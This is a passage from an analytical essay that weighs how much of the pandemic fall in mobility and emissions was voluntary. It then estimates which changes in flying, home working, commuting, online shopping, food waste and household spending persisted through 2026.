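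The most direct challenge to the border method is that an order may also affect people across the border. Elenev, Quintero and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Spillover Effects from Staggered Adoption of Health Policies*, tested this with sets of three counties in a row. In one set, Ray County, Missouri, adopted an order on 25 March. Caldwell County, next to Ray, and Daviess County, which borders Caldwell but not Ray, both waited until 6 April. The study could therefore use Daviess to estimate what would have happened in Caldwell without an order next door.

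Across 474 such triplets, visits fell by 10.4% in the county with the order and by 4.4% in its neighbour, both relative to the third county. Comparing only the first two counties gives a difference of 6 points, close to Goolsbee and Syverson's 7%, but misses over two-fifths of the effect. Even 10.4% is small beside a fall of 60%, and the estimate comes from a nine-day window and from counties more rural than average.

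Visits in the neighbouring county fell by 5.8% where the two counties shared a local television market, but by only 1.8% where they did not. Some of the fall came from residents of the first county making fewer trips across the border. But Elenev, Quintero and colleagues (2025) found in *Staggered Health Policy Adoption* that much more of it came from the neighbouring county's own residents staying in, though no law required them to. They had apparently learned from the news that officials nearby thought the danger was serious.

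If an order could persuade people it didn't apply to, it probably persuaded some of the people it covered as well. The study therefore raises the estimate of how much orders achieved, but makes it harder to attribute all of that effect to compulsion.

### When the virus came back

In the autumn of 2020, deaths rose again and governments tightened their rules. *Transportation CO2 emissions stayed high despite recurrent COVID outbreaks* (2021) reports that this second wave reduced transport emissions again, but by less than the first wave had in spring. This suggests that neither deaths nor rules had a fixed effect on travel.

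*Global patterns of daily CO2 emissions reductions in the first year of COVID-19* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares total CO2 emissions with Covid-19 deaths in ten large countries. Between March and May, about 3,120 people a day died of Covid-19 in these countries, and emissions were 5.7 million tonnes a day below 2019. Between October and December, daily deaths were 50% higher, but the cut in emissions was 91% smaller. Part of this difference came from power stations and industry, which had recovered by August. Road transport is a fairer guide to personal behaviour. Worldwide, its emissions were 33.7% below 2019 in April and 6.8% below in December, so the cut had shrunk by four-fifths. In spring, emissions in the ten countries had fallen most when deaths were high and rules were strict, but from October to December the size of the cut was unrelated to how strict the rules were. People's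 movements also followed deaths less closely than before, which suggests that fewer people were staying in out of fear.

One explanation for the smaller cut is that the autumn rules were weaker. Britain, for example, at first kept pubs, gyms and restaurants open at limited capacity, with a 10 pm curfew. *The impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on surface passenger transport* (Mannattuparambil, Shan and Hubacek, 2022) relates travel in 21 countries to an index of how strict the rules were, from 0 to 100, with a separate term for each wave of infection. Its equation implies that, under equally strict rules, driving was about 24 percentage points closer to normal in the second wave than in the first. Each extra point of strictness was associated with 0.88 percentage points less driving, so the index would have had to fall by about 27 points to produce that difference by itself. Weaker rules are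 therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, although the index doesn't measure how well people obeyed and the two waves came in different seasons.

The remaining explanations are fatigue and adaptation. People may tire of precautions while the danger stays the same, or they may find ways to live with the danger, such as masks, limited numbers and booking ahead. Syverson told Chicago Booth, his university's business school, that people take precautions only until the annoyance and inconvenience outweigh the reduction in their own risk. Fatigue makes precautions more annoying and adaptation makes staying at home less necessary, so both lead people to go out again.

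Total travel therefore can't show whether people had tired of precautions or adapted to the risk, but their choice of transport gives some indication. Between the waves, the average daily cut in emissions from private transport halved, while the cut from public transport shrank by only a third. People who were simply tired of precautions might have returned to both equally. The quicker return to cars, where people don't share air with strangers, looks more like adaptation, although operators had also cut bus and train services, which may have slowed the return to public transport.

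Whether the main cause was fatigue or adaptation matters for the claim that the shutdown is a model for lasting change. If it was fatigue, people will not keep up a burdensome restraint even while the danger lasts. If it was adaptation, people had found an easier way to protect themselves rather than lost the will to do so. Neither explanation supports the hope that the reduction in travel itself would last.

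### Three hard cases

If trains are still running, a man who stops taking them because he is afraid of catching the virus has changed his behaviour, but not his opinion of trains. Mannattuparambil and colleagues cite surveys in which the risk of infection had replaced time, comfort and money as the main influence on how people travelled. They also cite falls in public transport use of 90% in Italy and France and 75% in the United Kingdom. Some of those passengers no longer had a service to use. Others drove instead, which does not help the climate.

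A woman who comes to like working at home after her office shuts is harder to classify, because the answer changes with time. In April 2020 she has no office to go to, so her missing commute is a forced reduction, however much she enjoys it. If the office reopens and she could return full-time but doesn't, it becomes a behaviour change. If her employer has given up the building, it remains forced. We can't tell from 2020 traffic counts which will happen, and if she says in a survey that she likes working at home, that is evidence only about what she may do later.

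Someone who saves during a shutdown because there is nothing to buy has not chosen to spend less. Unlike someone who has lost his job, he still has the money, so he may spend more when the shops and theatres reopen than he would have without the crisis. If he saves because he fears losing his job, he has made a choice, but he would probably reverse it once his job was secure. He has become a thriftier person only if he goes on saving when the shops are open and his income is safe. Bank records from the spring of 2020 would show the same rising balance in all three cases.

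### How much of the fall people chose

Most of the fall in visits to shops and restaurants in rich countries was probably voluntary, though less than the nine-tenths that Goolsbee and Syverson's figures suggest. For movement in general across the world, a better guess is that about half of the fall was voluntary.

The voluntary share of the fall in CO2 emissions must be lower, because much of that fall had little to do with people deciding to stay in. Surface transport made up 43% of the fall on 7 April 2020. If half to nine-tenths of that part was voluntary, and all the rest of the fall was forced, then people chose between about a fifth and two-fifths of the total. Both assumptions are crude. The range is too high because surface transport includes lorries and ships, and too low because some people would have refused to fly even with the borders open. But it is hard to see how personal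 choice could explain most of the fall in emissions.

Even the voluntary share of the change was almost entirely people avoiding infection. It meets the definition of behaviour change, and it shows that millions of people can alter their routines within days without a law to make them. But their reason for doing so was temporary. A forecaster should therefore expect fear-driven reductions to fade much as forced ones do, except that they fade when people stop worrying about the virus rather than when the government lifts its orders.

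## Which changes in travel and work lasted

The years from 2023 onwards are the best test of the third premise, that the changes last, because most of the restrictions and fear had gone by then. In 2025 airlines carried more passengers than before the pandemic, but Americans still worked from home about four times as often as they had before it.

The airline figures in the table below come from *Global Outlook for Air Transport* (2026), a report by IATA, the airlines' trade association. Its 2025 figures are estimates. The home-working figures cover the United States. The first two come from *The Global Persistence of Work from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2025), and the latest comes from *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The retention rates use the 2019 level as the baseline.

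| Activity | 2019 | Low point | Latest | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air passengers | 4,560 million | 1,779 million (2020) | 4,967 million (2025) | −0.15 |
| Distance flown by passengers (2019 = 100) | 100 | 34 (2020) | 109 (2025) | −0.14 |
| Flights | 37.5 million | 19.7 million (2020) | 38.9 million (2025) | −0.08 |
| Airline fuel | 96 billion gallons | 52 billion (2020) | 104 billion (2025) | −0.18 |
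| US paid workdays at home | about 6% | about 60% (spring 2020) | about 26% (July 2026) | 0.37 |

### Flying

The retention rate for air passengers was 0.81 in 2021, 0.40 in 2022 and 0.05 in 2023, and it turned negative in 2024. The 2021 rate was a very poor guide to people's lasting interest in flying, because travel rules still caused much of that year's gap and passengers came back as the rules were lifted.

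But air travel is still below its earlier growth path. According to IATA's *The Long-Term Trends in Global GDP-RPK Growth* (2026), the total distance flown by paying passengers grew by 5.2% a year between 1990 and 2019. If that had continued, people would have flown about 36% further in 2025 than in 2019. They actually flew about 9% further, roughly a fifth less than the trend implies. With that trend as the baseline instead of the 2019 level, the retention rate for 2025 is 0.37 rather than −0.14.

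IATA's *Long-Term Air Transport Passenger Demand Projections* (2026) describes this gap as a lasting scar. It argues that air travel and the world economy grew in step for three decades, that the pandemic broke the link, and that even rapid growth won't close the gap by 2050. Part of this argument is doubtful because it relies on the world economy growing by 5.3% a year before the pandemic, whereas IATA's June outlook puts average growth since the 1970s at about 3%.

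The old trend is also a high baseline. IATA expects air travel to grow by only 2.9% to 3.3% a year until 2050, partly because markets grow more slowly as they mature. Some of that slowdown would probably have come without a pandemic. If the baseline grows by 3.1% a year from 2019, the retention rate for 2025 is 0.16. The rate is negative if the baseline grows by less than about 1.5% a year.

Travellers did not necessarily choose to give up the flights that are missing from the trend. IATA (2026) reports that airlines filled a record 83.6% of their seats in 2025 and kept old aircraft in service because manufacturers delivered new ones late. Its director general, Willie Walsh, said people "clearly wanted to travel more". He speaks for an industry that wants more planes and more government support, but full cabins are hard to explain if customers had lost interest. Trips that people gave up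 because seats were scarce or too expensive are forced reductions.

The shutdown's lasting effect on air travel is better measured in 2025 than in 2026, when traffic fell because of an oil shock rather than a change of habit. Air strikes on Iran and the retaliation that followed closed the Strait of Hormuz to commercial shipping on 28 February 2026, and the price of jet fuel roughly doubled. In June, IATA still expected passenger traffic to grow by 2.1% over the year. In October, traffic was 0.3% lower than a year earlier, the third monthly decline in a row, according to IATA's *Air Passenger Demand Falls 0.3% in October* (2026).

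### Emissions from flying

Aviation's emissions have grown more slowly than its traffic. *Aviation operational gains offset by industry growth* (2026), an article from the British aerospace trade body ADS, gives estimates by the consultancy IBA of 935 million tonnes of CO2 in 2019, 925 million in 2024 and almost 960 million in 2025, about 3% above 2019. CO2 emissions are roughly proportional to the fuel burned, so IATA's fuel estimates imply a larger increase of about 8%. On either estimate, the fall in aviation emissions during the pandemic had fully reversed by 2025.

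Emissions have not kept pace with traffic because of how airlines run their planes. IBA estimates that carrying a tonne of passengers or freight one kilometre produced 860 grams of CO2 in 2018 and 690 grams by September 2025, a 20% drop. Passengers were flying further than ever, but a forecaster who looked only at emissions might conclude that they had chosen to fly less.

Europe had a different pattern. In 2024, the number of flights from European airports was 96% of its 2019 level, but their emissions were 98%, according to an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) reported in The Brussels Times. The average flight therefore produced slightly more CO2 than before. Emissions from flights within Europe had already passed their 2019 level, at 71.5 million tonnes compared with 67.3 million. Some of those routes have a usable train service, so one might have expected new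 habits to show there.

According to T&E's *Ryanair's global emissions are now 50% higher than in 2019*, low-cost airlines drove the growth in European aviation emissions. Flights leaving Europe emitted 195 million tonnes in 2025, 2% more than before the pandemic.

### Business trips

The evidence of a lasting fall in business travel is better. In 2025, the Global Business Travel Association forecast that companies' spending on it that year would be 14% below the pre-pandemic level after inflation (Northstar Meetings Group, *GBTA Projects Slower Business Travel Growth in 2025-'26*). Spending then grew by 8.4%, not the forecast 6.6% (WICPA, *Global business travel spending expected to hit record $1.7T in 2026*, 2026). If the association's inflation estimate was right, the faster growth reduces the shortfall to 12% or 13%.

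Inflation hides this shortfall in cash totals. GBTA (2026) expects companies to spend a record $1.71 trillion in 2026, but much of the recent increase comes from higher prices. Hotel Dive (2026) reports that GBTA expects spending to grow by 7.2% this year and the number of trips by only 1.3%, from 1.82 billion to 1.84 billion. GBTA's chief executive, Suzanne Neufang, said that companies had become more selective about travel.

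The retention rate for business travel can only be estimated roughly. If business travel fell by 61% in 2020, as total air passenger numbers did, a remaining shortfall of 12% or 13% gives a rate of about 0.2. Business travel may have fallen further, which would make the rate lower. Spending is also an imperfect guide to the number of trips.

Some kinds of business travel have probably fallen more than others. Travel Tomorrow reports that group hotel bookings, a measure of demand for conferences and other events, had reached 97% of their 2019 level by the last quarter of 2025. If events have nearly recovered while total spending has not, companies have probably cut back more on travel to ordinary meetings, which are easier to hold by video.

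A company that could send someone to Frankfurt but holds a video call instead has changed its behaviour, so at least part of this fall supports the third premise. But total passenger numbers are 9% above their 2019 level, probably because people travelling for holidays or to see family have more than replaced the lost business travellers.

### Working from home

Working from home is the strongest candidate for a lasting change, and economists have measured it unusually well. Barrero, Bloom, Davis and colleagues have run a monthly online survey of Americans since May 2020. It covers people aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in an earlier year. For the main question, respondents report whether they worked six hours or more on each day of the previous week and, if so, where. The researchers weight the answers to match the workforce in age, sex, education and earnings.

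Americans worked 5% to 7% of their paid days at home in 2019, according to the American Time Use Survey, in which people record what they did on a given day. The share reached nearly 60% in the spring of 2020, fell to about 28% by mid-2023 and was about 26% in July 2026. The retention rate is therefore between 0.36 and 0.38, depending on the 2019 figure used.

Home working was already growing slowly before the pandemic, so a flat baseline might exaggerate the lasting effect. Barrero and colleagues calculate that the increase since 2019 equals almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace, which implies a pace of about half a percentage point a year. If the baseline rises at that pace, the retention rate is still 0.31. The change of baseline makes little difference, which is a good reason to trust the result, whereas for flying a reasonable change of baseline turns a negative retention rate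 into one of more than a third.

The main weakness is that the two figures being compared come from different surveys. People who answer online questionnaires may also use computers more than average, and so be more likely to have jobs they can do at home, even after weighting. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) examined why surveys disagree about how much people work from home. It found that the differences shrink greatly when the surveys cover the same people and ask about the same thing in the same way. Its preferred estimate for 2025 was a quarter of paid workdays, close to the monthly survey's figure.

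An average of a quarter doesn't mean that most people work at home one or two days a week. In the year to August 2026, 62% of full-time employees worked entirely on their employer's premises, 26% split their week between the two places and 12% worked entirely at home. The share of days worked at home also depends heavily on education:

| Highest education | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 31.4% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
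| One to three years of college | 39.0% | 25.9% | 23.1% |
| Four-year degree | 54.5% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| Graduate degree | 59.0% | 36.0% | 32.7% |

The 2020 column starts in May, so it misses the height of the first lockdowns, and the 2026 column covers only part of the year. Barrero and colleagues describe these patterns as "stabilizing since about 2023". That fits the least educated group, but the figure for people with four-year degrees has fallen another four percentage points since then. At that pace, it would take more than 18 years to fall to the 2019 average for all workers. The change is lasting, though its present level may not be permanent.

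### Orders to return to the office

Many employers, especially in finance and technology, have called their staff back to the office, but the effect on the national figures has been small. *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026) gives the share of days worked at home as 27.3% in December 2025, 24.5% in January 2026 and 26.9% in March. Monthly changes like these could be mistaken for a collapse or a revival of home working. The yearly averages are more reliable and show a slow decline.

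One reason for the small effect may be that employers expect resistance. Outsource Accelerator, a trade site, reports that 49% of Americans who split their week between home and office would comply with an order to return full-time, up from 46% in late 2024. The others said they would look for another job or resign. Fewer would probably leave than these answers suggest, because threatening to quit in a survey is much easier than quitting, particularly when jobs are scarce.

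Employers' plans are more useful evidence. Since mid-2022, employers have planned for about as many days of home working as their staff have actually done. This suggests that most firms do not regard home working as a leftover from the pandemic, since they would then probably plan for much less of it in the year ahead.

Employees who have worked at home since 2020 would like to do so about half a day a week more than they do now. This helps with the hard case of the woman who came to like working at home after her office shut. Six years later, most people in her position seem to work at home because they want to, and their employers limit how often they can. Some people whose employers gave up the building no doubt work at home against their wishes, but they cannot be typical if the average worker wants more days at home. Most of the home working that remains is therefore behaviour change,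 even though it began as forced reduction.

### Home working outside the United States

Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues surveyed 16,422 full-time workers with degrees in 40 countries between November 2024 and February 2025. In the 22 countries they had also surveyed earlier, the average time worked from home fell from 1.6 days a week in 2022 to 1.33 in 2023, then only slightly, to 1.27, in the latest survey. They conclude that home working has settled at a new level.

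The survey is good evidence that home working has levelled off, but it can't show how much of the increase lasted worldwide. It has no comparable figure for 2019 and includes only graduates, who work at home much more than other people. A country with few graduates could have a high average in this survey but hardly any home working overall.

Differences between countries are also large. Graduates in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia typically work at home 1.5 to 2 days a week, those in Europe and Latin America about one, and those in several East Asian countries well under one. The ranking hardly changed between surveys, which suggests that the differences come from fairly permanent features of each country. Zarate, Barrero and colleagues found in *Why Working from Home Varies across Countries and People* that cultural individualism accounts for 29% of the variation. The American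 retention rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate in Japan or South Korea.

### Commuting, public transport, cars and bicycles

More home working means less commuting. If Americans worked 94% of their paid days away from home in 2019 and 74% in 2026, the average worker now makes about a fifth fewer commutes. In the spring of 2020, people who still had work made fewer than half as many commutes as in 2019. The retention rate is again 0.37, because this calculation counts each day worked away from home as one commute. It does not account for how far people travel or by what means.

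Public transport use fell more than any other form of everyday travel. Corker, Mitev and colleagues collected data from Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden up to December 2020 for *The impact of COVID-19 related regulations and restrictions on mobility*. British train use fell by 95% in the first lockdown. Public transport use fell by 40% to 60% in Sweden's three most populated regions, where the rules were much looser.

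In London, Underground journeys were 94% below their 2019 level in April and May 2020 and 64% below it between mid-August and mid-October. Bus journeys were 80% below their 2019 level in spring and 42% below it in October. After about five months, the retention rates were therefore 0.68 for the Underground and 0.53 for buses. One possible reason is that a larger share of Underground passengers had office jobs they could do at home. Neither rate reliably predicts later years, as the air passenger rate of 0.81 in 2021 shows.

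During the pandemic, between 41% and 60% of Dutch people who would normally have taken public transport drove instead, depending on which kind of public transport they had used before. Between 14% and 57% cycled, and between 17% and 38% walked. Many of the new drivers expected to keep driving, but only passenger and traffic counts from after the pandemic can show how many did.

Where the switch from public transport to driving lasts, it can add more emissions than working at home saves. Suppose that driving to work produces four times as much CO2 as taking the train, and that someone who used to take the train five days a week now drives on three days and works at home on two. They make 40% fewer commutes, but their commuting produces 2.4 times as much CO2. A fall in public transport use therefore reduces emissions only if the passengers stay at home, walk or cycle instead.

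Car traffic fell by 50% to 70% in Britain between March and May 2020, and by 10% to 30% on Swedish weekdays. Any lasting fall in driving has been too small to keep the world's emissions from oil below their 2019 level, which they passed in 2024. Those emissions also come from lorries, planes and factories, and growth in poorer countries could hide a fall in richer ones. But a much smaller share of the fall in driving than of the rise in home working has probably lasted, because most car journeys are not commutes to jobs that people can do at home.

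Cycling appeared to boom in 2020, but the largest increases were measured against March, which is a poor baseline because more people cycle in summer than in March every year. In data from the British phone network O2, cycling trips were 100% to 200% above their March 2020 level in April to June, and 50% to 80% above it in July to October. Compared with the same months of 2019, hires of London's hire bicycles were 34% lower in April, 15% higher in May and 18% higher in September.

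In Stockholm, cycling fell modestly on weekdays and rose by 30% to 100% at weekends, which suggests that many of the new cyclists were riding for pleasure. Such rides are good for their health but save CO2 only if they replace car trips.

### What home working did for emissions

Home working can lower emissions by much less than the fall in commuting suggests, because people use energy and make journeys on the days they stay at home. One can write the net effect over a week, in kilograms of CO2, as:

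net saving = commuting emissions before − commuting emissions now − extra energy used at home − extra trips from home + energy saved at the office

A hypothetical worker drives 30 kilometres a day to the office and back, in a car that emits 0.17 kg of CO2 per kilometre. Her five commutes produce 25.5 kg a week. Working at home two days a week saves 10.2 kg. In winter, the extra gas she burns to heat the house on those days emits 2 kg a day, which reduces the saving by 4 kg. If she also drives 10 kilometres to the gym or the shops on each day at home, a trip she used to fit into her commute, that reduces it by another 3.4 kg. Her net saving is then 2.8 kg a week, little more than a quarter of the 10.2 kg she saves by commuting less.

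If she then moves further out of the city because she commutes only three days a week, and her round trip grows from 30 to 50 kilometres, she travels 150 kilometres a week, the same as before the pandemic. The commuting saving disappears, and with the heating and the extra driving, her emissions are 7.4 kg a week higher than before the pandemic. In general, someone who goes from five office days to three saves nothing on commuting if the new journey is at least two-thirds longer than the old one.

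The opposite can also happen. If her partner is already at home, the house needs little extra heating. If her employer gives up a floor of the office, the saving on heat and light there could exceed what she uses at home, but if the company heats the same building for fewer people, it saves almost nothing. A worker who used to take an electric train saves very little CO2 by not commuting, so a day at home in winter may well increase her emissions.

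Corker and colleagues hypothesise that more home working reduces the use of cars and public transport and so lowers emissions. They also argue that the energy saved on transport did not simply reappear as energy use in homes, because global energy emissions fell by 5.8% in 2020. That evidence is weak, since the total also reflects closed factories and grounded aircraft, and emissions from homes did rise during the first lockdowns. Measuring the net effect properly would require following the same households over several years, including their fuel bills, weekend driving and any house moves.

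The effect is likely to be small in any case. Corker and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that annual emissions would fall by 24 million tonnes if everyone in the world who could work at home did so one day a week. This is a projection, but it assumes an amount of home working close to what lasted. In the United States, home working has increased since 2019 by an average of one day a week across all workers, including those who can't work at home.

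A saving of 24 million tonnes is about 0.06% of the world's fossil CO2 emissions, and just over 1% of the fall in 2020. IBA estimates that aviation emissions grew by about 25 million tonnes between 2019 and 2025, enough to cancel that saving.

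## Which changes in spending, food and home energy use lasted

During the first lockdown, people bought fewer clothes, ate out less and threw away less food. Some campaigners saw this as a sign that rich societies were losing interest in buying things. Andrew Simms of the Rapid Transition Alliance still argued this in September 2023, but most of his figures came from 2020 and 2021. Later figures give this view little support, though a few of the habits partly lasted.

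### What people bought instead

Total consumer spending fell in 2020, but the mix of goods and services changed far more. According to official US accounts, after inflation, Americans bought roughly 5% more goods than in 2019 and 6% or 7% fewer services, such as restaurant meals, haircuts and flights. Someone whose gym had closed, for example, might have spent the membership fee on an exercise bike rather than consuming less.

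The saving rate, the share of after-tax income that households do not spend, gives a better idea of how far total spending fell. In the United States it was about 7% in 2019 and passed 30% in April 2020, when shops were shut and the government was sending out relief payments. By 2022 it was below 5%, and in 2025 it was still lower than in 2019. The retention rate against a 2019 baseline is therefore slightly negative. High inflation made saving harder in 2022, so people were not necessarily spending freely, but the low rate suggests that few of those who saved more in 2020 had become thriftier.

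Restaurants lost more sales than most businesses and then recovered. Sales at American restaurants and bars roughly halved between February and April 2020. By mid-2021 they had passed their pre-pandemic level, without adjusting for inflation, and by 2025 they were well over a third above it, although most of that increase was inflation.

### British shoppers in May and October 2020

The Centre for Climate Change and Social Transformations (CAST), a British research centre, asked the same people about their habits twice in 2020. CAST's *How has COVID-19 impacted low-carbon lifestyles and attitudes towards climate action?* (2020) covers the first survey, of 1,526 people in late May. CAST's *Tracking the effect of COVID-19 on low-carbon behaviours and attitudes* (2020) reports the answers that 1,338 of them gave in the autumn, nearly all before England's second lockdown began on 5 November.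 The last column of the table shows the retention rates calculated from these answers.

| Share of people who | Before the pandemic | May 2020 | October 2020 | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopped for groceries online | 13% | 28% | 27% | 0.93 |
| Spent money on eating out or takeaways | 85.4% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| Threw away at least some food | 92.1% | 84% | 89.3% | 0.35 |
| Bought clothes or shoes recently | 90.9% | 37.5% | 72.7% | 0.34 |
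| Bought a TV or computer in the last three months | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.3% | 0.26 |
| Bought a phone or tablet in the last three months | 17.5% | 8.5% | 16.9% | 0.07 |
| Bought a large appliance in the last three months | 10.7% | 4.6% | 10.3% | 0.07 |
| Always switched off unused lights and appliances | 20.8% | 26.6% | 20.6% | −0.03 |
| Bought furniture in the last three months | 10% | 5% | 13.3% | −0.66 |

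Five months after the first survey, people had largely gone back to buying things but were still avoiding restaurants and supermarkets, where they might catch the virus. The two highest rates may therefore reflect continuing fear more than new tastes. The "before" figures also rely on what people remembered in May. Most rows show how many people bought something, not how much they spent, so a man who used to buy ten shirts and now buys one still counts as a buyer of clothes.

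People's plans for after the restrictions also changed quickly. In May, 47% said they would fly less for holidays, but by October only 36% said so. The share who meant to use public transport less fell from 52% to 42%. CAST suggested that people might have become less worried about the virus.

### Buying less or buying later

The negative rate for furniture suggests that some people postponed purchases from spring to autumn. Such delays can make a retention rate very misleading if an analyst measures it too early.

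If a shop that normally sells 100 sofas a month sells only 40 a month during a three-month shutdown, it loses 180 sales. If all 180 customers buy their sofas over the following six months instead, the shop sells 130 a month. The retention rate in those months is (100 − 130) ÷ (100 − 40), or −0.5, and it is zero once sales return to 100 a month.

Now suppose that a tenth of the usual customers have permanently lost interest in new sofas. Demand is then 90 a month, and the shop has only 150 postponed sales to catch up on, or 25 a month for six months. During those months it sells 115 sofas a month, which gives a retention rate of −0.25. Sales then settle at 90 a month and the rate at 0.17. An analyst who measured the rate during the first six months would mistake a lasting fall in demand for a rise.

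The error can also go the other way. If the shop has reopened but customers are waiting to see whether they keep their jobs, it might sell 70 sofas a month. The rate would be 0.5, even if they all meant to buy eventually.

Adding up purchases over the whole period partly solves this problem. In the two three-month periods that the British surveys covered, about 18 people in 100 bought furniture, compared with an expected 20. If we ignore the summer months in between, people had therefore made up about two-thirds of the spring shortfall. Some of the autumn buyers probably wanted a desk for working at home, which is new demand rather than a postponed purchase.

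The share of people buying a phone, by contrast, returned to normal without going above it, so the sales lost in spring were still missing in October. If everyone replaces a phone six months late and then goes back to replacing phones as often as before, the makers never recover those six months of sales, even though nobody has changed a habit for good.

Restaurant meals are harder to postpone, because few people make up for missed ones by eating out more later. Catch-up spending therefore causes less distortion in a retention rate for eating out.

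### Online shopping

Online retail appears to have kept all of its pandemic gains, but most or all of the lasting increase would probably have happened anyway. Its share of American retail sales jumped from about 11% in 2019 to about 16% in the second quarter of 2020. The share had slipped to 14.9% by the end of 2022, according to FRED (2024), the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It then began to climb again and was 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).

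The table compares a flat baseline with one that rises by 0.9 percentage points a year. The online share grew by that much between early 2025 and early 2026, and at a similar pace in the years before the pandemic.

| Quarter | Online share of US retail sales | Retention rate, flat baseline | Retention rate, rising baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2020 | about 16% | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 14.9% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
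| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 15.6% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17.1% | 1.2 | 0 |

With a flat baseline, the rate ends above 1, which would mean that the effect has grown since the shutdown ended. A rising baseline is more believable. It implies that the pandemic brought forward several years of growth and that the pre-pandemic trend has since reached the same level. Many people who first ordered groceries online in April 2020 would have started by now anyway.

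The result still depends on the assumed trend. If that trend were only 0.7 percentage points a year, matching the share's actual rise in the year to late 2023, nearly a third of the jump would remain. The figures are also not strictly comparable, because the Census Bureau removed businesses without employees from the series in April 2025 (Census Bureau, *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026*, 2026).

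Online sales are growing quickly again, though a lockdown six years earlier is unlikely to explain it. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports that online sales were 10.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while all retail sales grew by 5.6%.

The online share of retail spending rose and fell more in Britain. It was about a fifth in 2019 and more than a third in early 2021, when many shops had to close again. It was 28.1% in October 2025, according to Britain's statistics office (ONS, 2025), and 29.4% in June 2026, the highest since April 2021 (ONS, 2026). ONS reported a month later that online sales had fallen by 3.9% in July and total sales by 0.6%, which implies a share of about 28.4%.

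About half of the British jump therefore remains if the share would otherwise have stayed flat. But the share was already growing by at least 1.2 percentage points a year before 2020, and growth of 1.2 points a year since 2019 would have brought it to the same level without a pandemic.

Even if the move to online shopping lasted, it would do little to support the argument that the shutdown is a model for meeting long-run risks, because buying something online instead of in a shop does not in itself reduce how much people buy.

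### Food waste

The British charity WRAP has asked people for years how much bread, milk, potatoes and chicken they throw away. The average reported was 24.1% in November 2019 and 13.7% in April 2020. It rose to 17.9% by June and stayed near that level until September.

Almost four in five people had adopted new ways of managing food, such as planning meals and freezing leftovers, at first because they feared shortages and trips to the shops (Circular Online's *Household food waste rising as restrictions relaxed*), not because they had become more worried about waste. Respondents to a smaller CAST survey of 284 people gave similar reasons. One said she planned carefully because going to the shop put her and other people's health at risk. Another noticed use-by dates because she was at home more. A tenth of respondents were wasting more food than before because they bought too much at once.

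These reasons weakened as restrictions eased. By the summer of 2021, reported waste was back at its pre-lockdown level and many people had dropped their new habits (Malloy, 2021, *Household food waste rising as restrictions relaxed*). A 22% fall in British food waste in November 2020 had disappeared within a year, although Simms cited it in 2023 as evidence of a change in habits.

Later surveys make it harder to tell whether the fall in food waste lasted. Resource, a trade publication, gives waste levels of 20.2% for 2023 and 21% for June 2024, and its article *Waste not, worry not* gives 18.8% for the following year. The table compares these figures with two baselines, the November 2019 survey and an earlier 2019 level of about 20.8%. The second is calculated from The Grocer's report that waste in April 2020 was 34% lower than in the same survey a year earlier.

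| Survey | Share of the four foods wasted | Retention rate, November 2019 baseline | Retention rate, earlier 2019 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 13.7% | 1 | 1 |
| June 2020 | 17.9% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 2023 | 20.2% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| June 2024 | 21.0% | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| Published March 2026 | 18.8% | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Two surveys from the same year give baselines more than three points apart, and whether any of the improvement remained in 2024 depends on which one is used. The latest rates are also higher than those of 2023, which a fading lockdown habit cannot explain. High food prices are a more likely cause. If people buy less bread because it costs more, the formula wrongly counts this as a retained effect of the pandemic.

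All these figures are self-reported, not measured. Press reports of the series also conflict. Resource says that 18.8% is higher than in any year since 2018 except 2024, but its own figure for 2023 contradicts this.

### Heating and lighting

American homes used about 2% more electricity in 2020 than in 2019, while shops, offices and other commercial buildings used about 5% less. In the British surveys, the share of people who always switched off unused lights and appliances rose by nearly six percentage points during the first lockdown, but had returned to its old level by October.

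About half of respondents in the May survey were worried about paying their energy bills, which CAST thought might partly explain why people were taking more care over energy use. It warned that such changes could reverse once the pressure had gone. If money was the reason, the saving was closer to a forced reduction than to a new preference for using less energy.

Later figures for home energy can't show how much of either change lasted, because gas and electricity prices rose steeply in Europe from late 2021. Many families couldn't afford their heating and turned it down, so their energy use in 2022 reflects the price rise much more than anything they learned in 2020.

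### Thirty Scots over a year

National surveys can show that a habit faded, but not why one household kept it and another dropped it. *Net zero behaviours in the recovery from COVID-19* (Mulholland, Millar and colleagues, 2021) followed 30 people in Scotland through four rounds of interviews, diaries and group discussions between July 2020 and June 2021. Twenty-five stayed until the end.

Cooking habits lasted best, with many participants still planning meals and cooking from scratch in June 2021, although some had gone back to quick, familiar dishes. Participants also felt they were buying fewer clothes and other non-food goods than before the pandemic. Recycling and household waste had largely returned to normal by autumn 2020, and many of those who had avoided supermarkets were shopping in them again. There was no clear change in how much meat people ate. Participants thought they were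 using more electricity at home, but this seldom worried them, and those who paid a fixed sum each month had not seen the increase in their bills.

A panel of 30 is too small to show how common these changes were, so Mulholland and colleagues also report answers from between 102 and 123 Scots in the CAST surveys, which ran until June 2021. The share who spent nothing on clothes and shoes in a typical month rose from 8% before the pandemic to 62% in May 2020, then fell to 31% in October and 25% the following June. The retention rate after about a year was 0.31, but with only 102 people in the last survey, it could easily be 0.2 or 0.45. Some restrictions were also still in force in June 2021.

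The same answers show that second-hand shopping in Scotland was about as common in June 2021 as before the first lockdown. The share of people who bought something second-hand at least once a month fell from 65% to 35% during that lockdown, then rose to 67% by June 2021. These figures cast doubt on another hopeful claim, an estimate cited by Simms that 33 million consumers bought used clothing for the first time in 2020. The estimate comes from ThredUP, a company that sells second-hand clothes.

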